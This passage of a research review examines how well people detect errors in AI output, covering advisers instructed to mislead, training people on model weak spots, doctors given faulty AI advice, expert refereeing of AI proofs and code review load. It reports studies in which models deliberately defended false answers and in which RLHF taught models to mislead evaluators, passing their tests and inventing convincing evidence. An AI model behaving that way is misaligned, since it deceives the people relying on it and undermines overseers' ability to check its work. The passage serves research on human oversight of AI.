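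Noticing a false argument also did not make people distrust its source. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, when students who received no feedback disagreed with the adviser, they ended up accepting 81% of its true claims and 48% of its false ones, so they had evidently sensed something wrong with many of the false claims. Yet by the last conversation, they trusted an adviser that had always been wrong as much as one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

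The reverse also happened in the first experiment. Students who had the always-wrong adviser rated its reliability at 2.5 out of seven, although most had just adopted its final answer. They also could not tell why it had been wrong. They thought honest error and deliberate deception were about equally likely, but the researchers had instructed it to mislead them.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants following the same instructions. GPT-5 persuaded people more easily, and they trusted it from the start. In the first conversation, participants who disagreed with GPT-5 adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. In the last conversation, they accepted 78% of GPT-5's true claims and 63% of its false ones, a d′ of about 0.4. For human advisers, the figures were 65% and 33%, a d′ of about 0.8. The difference in d′ is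 not statistically significant, but it fits the idea that a more skilful arguer makes flaws harder to see.

High initial trust is a problem whenever a new model comes out. If people approach it as they approached GPT-5, they will trust it at first and become more careful only after learning about its mistakes. None of the four experiments replaced the adviser halfway through, so they do not show whether people who have learned to distrust one model also distrust its successor. This distrust would not necessarily help, because if the successor no longer had the old faults, people would reject its correct answers.

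Jones and colleagues tested an unusual situation, in which a model deliberately defended false answers and participants gained nothing by being right. All five conversations took place in one session. People might learn more from months of work in which mistakes have consequences for them. Repeated exposure alone is less promising. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds and relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But the tasks changed from round to round, so the study does not show whether practice had any effect.

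### Teaching the kinds of question a model gets wrong

Another approach is to warn people about a model's weak spots before they use it. Researchers test the model on many questions with known answers, look for patterns among the questions it gets wrong, and turn each pattern into advice, such as "do not use the model for linear equations in one variable". People then study the advice and practise applying it.

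Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested lessons on when an AI is wrong, using two kinds of AI, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. According to the paper's slides, the lessons raised accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6% among people working with an image-recognition program. They did not help people who used GPT-3.5 to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

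The slides suggest that the lessons may have been unnecessary because people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when an answer might be wrong. For example, it sometimes wrote that none of the options was clearly correct. The same lessons could be more useful with a model that explains its wrong answers confidently.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons for the failure. They first asked whether GPT-3.5 had any weak spots worth teaching, and used two measures to decide:

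coverage = wrong answers within the pattern / all of the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong, and that it answered 60 questions about fractions, 30 wrong and 30 right. The pattern "fractions" then has a coverage of 30% and an error ratio of 1. A lesson needs both to be reasonably high. A vague pattern such as "complex problems" might cover most of the errors but also include many questions that the model gets right. A very narrow pattern might have a high error ratio but rarely come up.

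Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of those questions wrong. GPT-3.5 had plenty of these patterns on MMLU. All five mathematics subjects qualified, as did two health subjects that together accounted for 36.7% of its errors on health questions. In mathematics, however, the lesson would amount to advising people not to use the model at all.

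The lessons may have described the weak spots badly. Stringham and colleagues tested several automatic ways of finding patterns and scored the descriptions from one (no match with a known pattern) to five (a perfect match). The method Mozannar and colleagues used never averaged more than 3.25. A simpler method, giving GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asking what they had in common, did better in many cases and reached 4.47 on MMLU mathematics. Descriptions that scored three often left out important details, so people could have learned them perfectly and still misapplied them.

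Stringham and colleagues also questioned how Mozannar and colleagues had measured success. A person may know that a model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it alone, so a useful lesson might not improve the joint accuracy of person and model. They therefore asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 MMLU questions. The participants then studied the earlier experiment's descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again.

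After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations) and unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement was about 20 percentage points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it.

This is encouraging, but the study had no untaught comparison group, and seeing the same questions twice may have helped participants. Another limitation is that the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers turned to them after many online workers in a pilot misunderstood the task or didn't take it seriously.

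The results by topic suggest that people overgeneralized some rules. Accuracy at predicting failures rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, which the lesson named. It fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because people applied descriptions that didn't fit those questions. Some participants were still right only 25% of the time after the lesson.

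Lessons like these also teach only part of fault-finding, because people learn to predict an error from the question alone. That can help a programmer decide which tasks to give a model, but it will not help her find the faulty line in the code it returns.

### Why the lessons shrink as models improve

Stringham and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o on MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems sorted by the curriculum standard each one tests. GPT-3.5 had five patterns worth teaching, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2% of its errors.

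A lesson about GPT-4o would therefore be easier to remember but much less useful. Someone who learned it perfectly and never used GPT-4o for the kind of problem it covered would still face almost nine in ten of the model's errors without warning. GPT-4o's remaining errors were mostly spread among kinds of problem that it usually got right.

Old lessons can also become misleading. At least four of the five warnings about GPT-3.5 no longer met the cut-off for GPT-4o. People who follow a warning that only just meets the cut-off reject two right answers for every wrong one. If a newer model gets only one such problem in 11 wrong, people who still follow the warning reject ten right answers for every wrong one.

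Teachers could lower the cut-off for better models, and Stringham and colleagues say this may be necessary to catch the rare failures of accurate systems. But people would then have more patterns to remember, and most of the warnings would be false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. In medicine, even a pattern in which the model is wrong one time in four may justify a warning.

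Somebody would also have to find the patterns again after each release. That requires many questions with known answers, and the new model has to get enough of them wrong to reveal a pattern.

Two models and one set of school problems are weak evidence for a general trend. On the same problems, Claude 3 Opus had four patterns worth teaching, while the smaller Sonnet and Haiku had seven each, so the number varies even among models of the same generation. GPT-4o's errors may also have clustered in ways that curriculum standards do not capture. The figures also leave out one standard with 0% accuracy, which would have been an obvious subject for a warning.

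### Doctors given faulty advice

Professionals might do better than students because they know their subject and have more reason to be careful. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

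Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience in reading mammograms therefore helped protect against bad suggestions, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after one. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who rated themselves more expert in a subject were no harder to mislead about it. But very few of them were advanced in any of the subjects, and self-rated knowledge is a poor proxy for years of practice.

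Training in AI use might add to this protection. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, trained doctors should have been able to identify these errors.

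Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These averages understate the harm in the cases with errors, because half of the cases in the faulty-advice group had sound recommendations. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points. The loss must have been larger among the doctors who read the bad advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

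The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it.

A later trial tested help at the moment of decision, rather than more training, with 72 doctors who had already been trained in AI. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), every doctor could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

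The ratings showed doctors where to look, which a general course or an adviser's overall record cannot do. Doctors do not have to remember anything to use them, and the people running the system can update them when a new model arrives. But the ratings came from three other language models, so doctors got a useful warning only when those models detected the error. The overall score also does not show whether doctors examined the flagged advice more closely and found the mistake, or just followed the traffic light.

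## Experts checking the work of stronger models

In the trials with doctors, researchers chose the mistakes and wrote them into the advice. In ordinary use, a model's training affects which mistakes it makes. If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, training can remove the mistakes people notice and leave the ones they miss.

### Errors that survive approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check answers that a model gave to the same questions before and after RLHF (training on human ratings). In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computing and engineering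 students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run their own tests. Participants did not know which version of the model had produced an answer.

Training used automatic rewards in place of human approval. For reading, the rewards came from programs trained to predict either which chatbot answers people generally prefer or how people judge arguments about similar passages. For programming, the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had relied on two or three simple tests.

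| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had barely become more accurate. With the second reading reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

The evaluators probably had not just become more lenient. On programming, approvals rose by 14.3 percentage points and errors by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, whereas more lenient evaluators would have approved more correct ones too. The reward seems to be the cause, because when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

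The trained models avoided the faults that evaluators looked for. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of the evaluator's tests, and one program that did so passed only 26.8% of the full set. The programs also became harder to read and had fewer of the edge-case errors that evaluators searched for first. On reading questions, the original model often contradicted itself while defending a wrong answer, but the trained model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Contradictions had been among the most useful cues for players of the RoFT game.

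A reviewer can come to approve a larger share of wrong answers without losing any skill. Suppose she approves 20% of wrong answers with obvious faults and 80% of those with subtle ones. If a model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two, she approves 50% of them. Training the model on her approval makes obvious faults rare, because she seldom approves answers that have them. Once nine in ten wrong answers have subtle faults, she approves 74% of all wrong answers, though she is as good at spotting each kind of fault as before.

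Suppose a course halves the rate at which she approves subtle faults, to 40%. Her overall rate drops to 38%. But if developers train the next model on her new verdicts, the faults she has learned to spot will become rare, and the remaining faults will be those the course didn't cover. A hospital avoids this loop if its doctors' verdicts never reach a developer, although its doctors may share blind spots with the people whose ratings the developer used.

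The experiment is weaker evidence of how well people could do with more time or training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but evaluators had three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not teach evaluators about the new faults, so nobody knows how much of the loss a course would have recovered. The models were also small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters. Even so, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, depending on the reward used.

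### Professionals who edit or rate AI work

For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI's test of chatbots' answers to medical questions, physicians wrote ideal answers, and some of the physicians started from a model's answers. Those who started from the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models improved on them, but those who started from the answers of its April 2025 models did not.

So within about seven months, physicians' edits stopped raising the average score. Physicians may still have corrected errors in the newer answers. The score combines many criteria, so fixing a dosage but cutting a useful warning could leave it unchanged. Physicians also don't usually write chatbot answers. They wrote the test's criteria, so they could still specify what a good answer should contain when they could no longer improve the answer as a whole.

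Experts can still catch large errors in material they know well. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos, then showed them an AI judge's scores and reasons, with some of the scores replaced by wrong ones. Given a random pair of one wrong score and one sound score, the experts would have agreed less with the wrong one about 77% of the time (d′ of about 1.0).

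Conditions favoured the experts in that study. They had already scored every video themselves, the instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, and each planted score differed from the original by at least two points on a five-point scale. The researchers also excluded errors that nobody could verify from the video, whereas RLHF tends to leave the errors that are hardest to verify.

### What referees find in AI proofs

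Research mathematics is a harder test, because few people can follow a given proof. In the First Proof project, mathematicians give AI systems problems they have solved but not yet published. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues recruited 30 experts to referee 39 proofs by four systems. Two or three specialists read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The editors passed 17 proofs, five as essentially flawless and 12 with minor revisions, and failed the other 22.

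Referees often found the fault at the hardest step. The routine parts of the proofs tended to be meticulously detailed, while the crucial part rested on "standard arguments" or on a paper that did not contain the result. One proof quoted a theorem equivalent to the problem itself, attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. Another cited a result as holding everywhere when it held only almost everywhere, a mistake that the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate. A referee can learn to go straight to the hardest step and look up the citations, but needs to know the field to recognise which step is hardest.

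In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) drew a smaller set of 16 proofs from the same reports to test an AI checker. Thirteen of the proofs are flawed, but this proportion is not an error rate, because the researchers left out one error-prone system and kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed, either that the proof needed major revisions or that it was essentially flawless. The disputed proofs they dropped may be the most informative about the limits of expert checking. On one proof in the full set, for example, referees debated between rejection and major revisions, and spent a long time trying to fill a gap that they thought was probably fillable.

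Neither set shows how many errors the referees missed, because both list only the errors the referees reported. Barkallah and colleagues' checker found 66% of the 24 reported errors in a single run, and about 23% of its objections matched none of them. The researchers counted all of these unmatched objections as false alarms, but some could be real errors that the referees overlooked.

Expert review has missed mistakes in other cases. In February 2026, OpenAI released attempts at First Proof's first set of problems and, after feedback from experts, said six were probably correct. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, mathematicians soon found possible holes in at least one of the six. Later, OpenAI released eleven preprints on central problems in mathematics. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker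 called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each preprint that OpenAI's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

Refereeing also takes a lot of expert time. Thirty experts met for two days, which is 60 expert-days, or about one and a half for each of the 39 proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one of the four systems, produced its ten proofs for $117, or about $12 each. One flawed proof from another system had the right approach, but a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it.

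AI proofs have since become better and cheaper, but no quicker to referee. For its third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) again brought 30 reviewers together for two days, this time to assess five systems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36 in total, and a more elaborate system that used several models solved nine. The writing in a third of that system's answers still received negative average scores. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that a solution counted as correct in this batch could still contain minor errors, and that the two batches should not be pooled because the problems and scoring changed.

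### Twice the code and fewer human reviews

Programmers face the same shortage of time on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for merging into a product. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

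The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that reviewers kept pace, because a developer can reverse a faulty change only after somebody notices the fault. It also doesn't show that human reviewers maintained the quality, since the code may have been good to begin with, or automated reviewers may have caught the faults.

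The company's output tripled while the number of human reviewers grew by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%.

This looks more like a lack of time than a lack of skill. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. AI-written code drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Not every comment identifies a fault, but reviewers who couldn't understand the code would probably have commented less.

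A rough calculation suggests that reviewing more changes can help almost as much as training reviewers to spot more faults. If faults are spread evenly over all changes, the share of faults a team catches is the share of changes it reviews multiplied by the share of faults it spots in them. A team that reviews 68% of changes and spots half the faults in them catches 34% of all faults. A very good course that raised the share spotted to 70% would bring the total to 48%. Going back to reviewing 89% of changes, without a course, would bring it to 45%.

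At this company, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. But in open-source AI software, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

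Reviewers are also using AI to save time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand the changes they were reviewing or guide their review, and 89% checked whether AI comments on those changes were valid. These reviewers now have to find faults in the AI's review as well as in the code.

### Giving reviewers an easier task

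When a model improves, reviewers can change their task so that it depends less on their skill, instead of having to get better at the same task. One way is to have a program look for faults and ask people only to confirm them. Experts confirmed the mistakes in OpenAI's eleven preprints this way. Checking a specific objection is usually easier than searching a whole proof for an error.

But people then depend on what the program finds. In one case in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, GPT-6 Pro repaired a faulty proof, and three further reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. Someone who had only the three earlier reviews would have had no reported error to check.

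Breaking the work into smaller pieces can help too. Barkallah and colleagues' checker rewrites a proof as self-contained modules, each with its assumptions, conclusion and argument, and checks them separately. With one run, it found 66% of the referees' errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proof. The researchers tested only AI checkers, but a human referee could use the same format to concentrate on the doubtful module. First Proof took a different approach in October and gave wrong answers negative scores, so a system scored better by withholding a doubtful proof than by leaving referees to find the fault.

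The most complete change is to have a computer check every step. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. At one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to read it. The communities around Lean and its library Mathlib certified the proof as correct the day after its release, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

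A checker like this gives the same result however persuasive a proof is, so it can't produce the selection for persuasiveness that Wen and colleagues observed. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that its definitions are right and that the proof adds no assumptions. The statement is only a few lines long, however strong the model that wrote the proof.

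Checking the statement is harder for less familiar results. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. One of the proofs that First Proof's referees rejected in June had a similar mismatch, since it established a weaker theorem than the one posed. A proof checker would have accepted a correct proof of that weaker theorem, and only a person who compared it with the original problem would have noticed the difference.

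The other 58% of OpenAI's results, about 216, still needed ordinary refereeing. At First Proof's rate of one and a half days of an expert's time per result, refereeing them would take more than 300 days. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

Some proofs are hard to formalise because Lean's libraries lack the definitions used in their field. Barkallah and colleagues note that translating research mathematics can take experts months or years, even with a lot of AI help. Formalisation may be getting easier, since Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that AI's ability to translate proofs into formal language was changing mathematics. A formal check also leaves out matters that referees care about, such as credit to earlier work. First Proof's reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

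Outside mathematics, answers are usually hard to check automatically because nobody has written down exactly what a correct answer is. Programmers can run tests, but these cover only the cases that someone thought of, and the models in Wen and colleagues' study learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' tests. A formal proof that a program is correct requires a complete specification, which most software lacks. No program can certify medical advice, a reading of a long document or the quality of a lesson. Experts can write criteria in advance, as the HealthBench physicians did, but a person or another model still has to judge whether an answer meets them.
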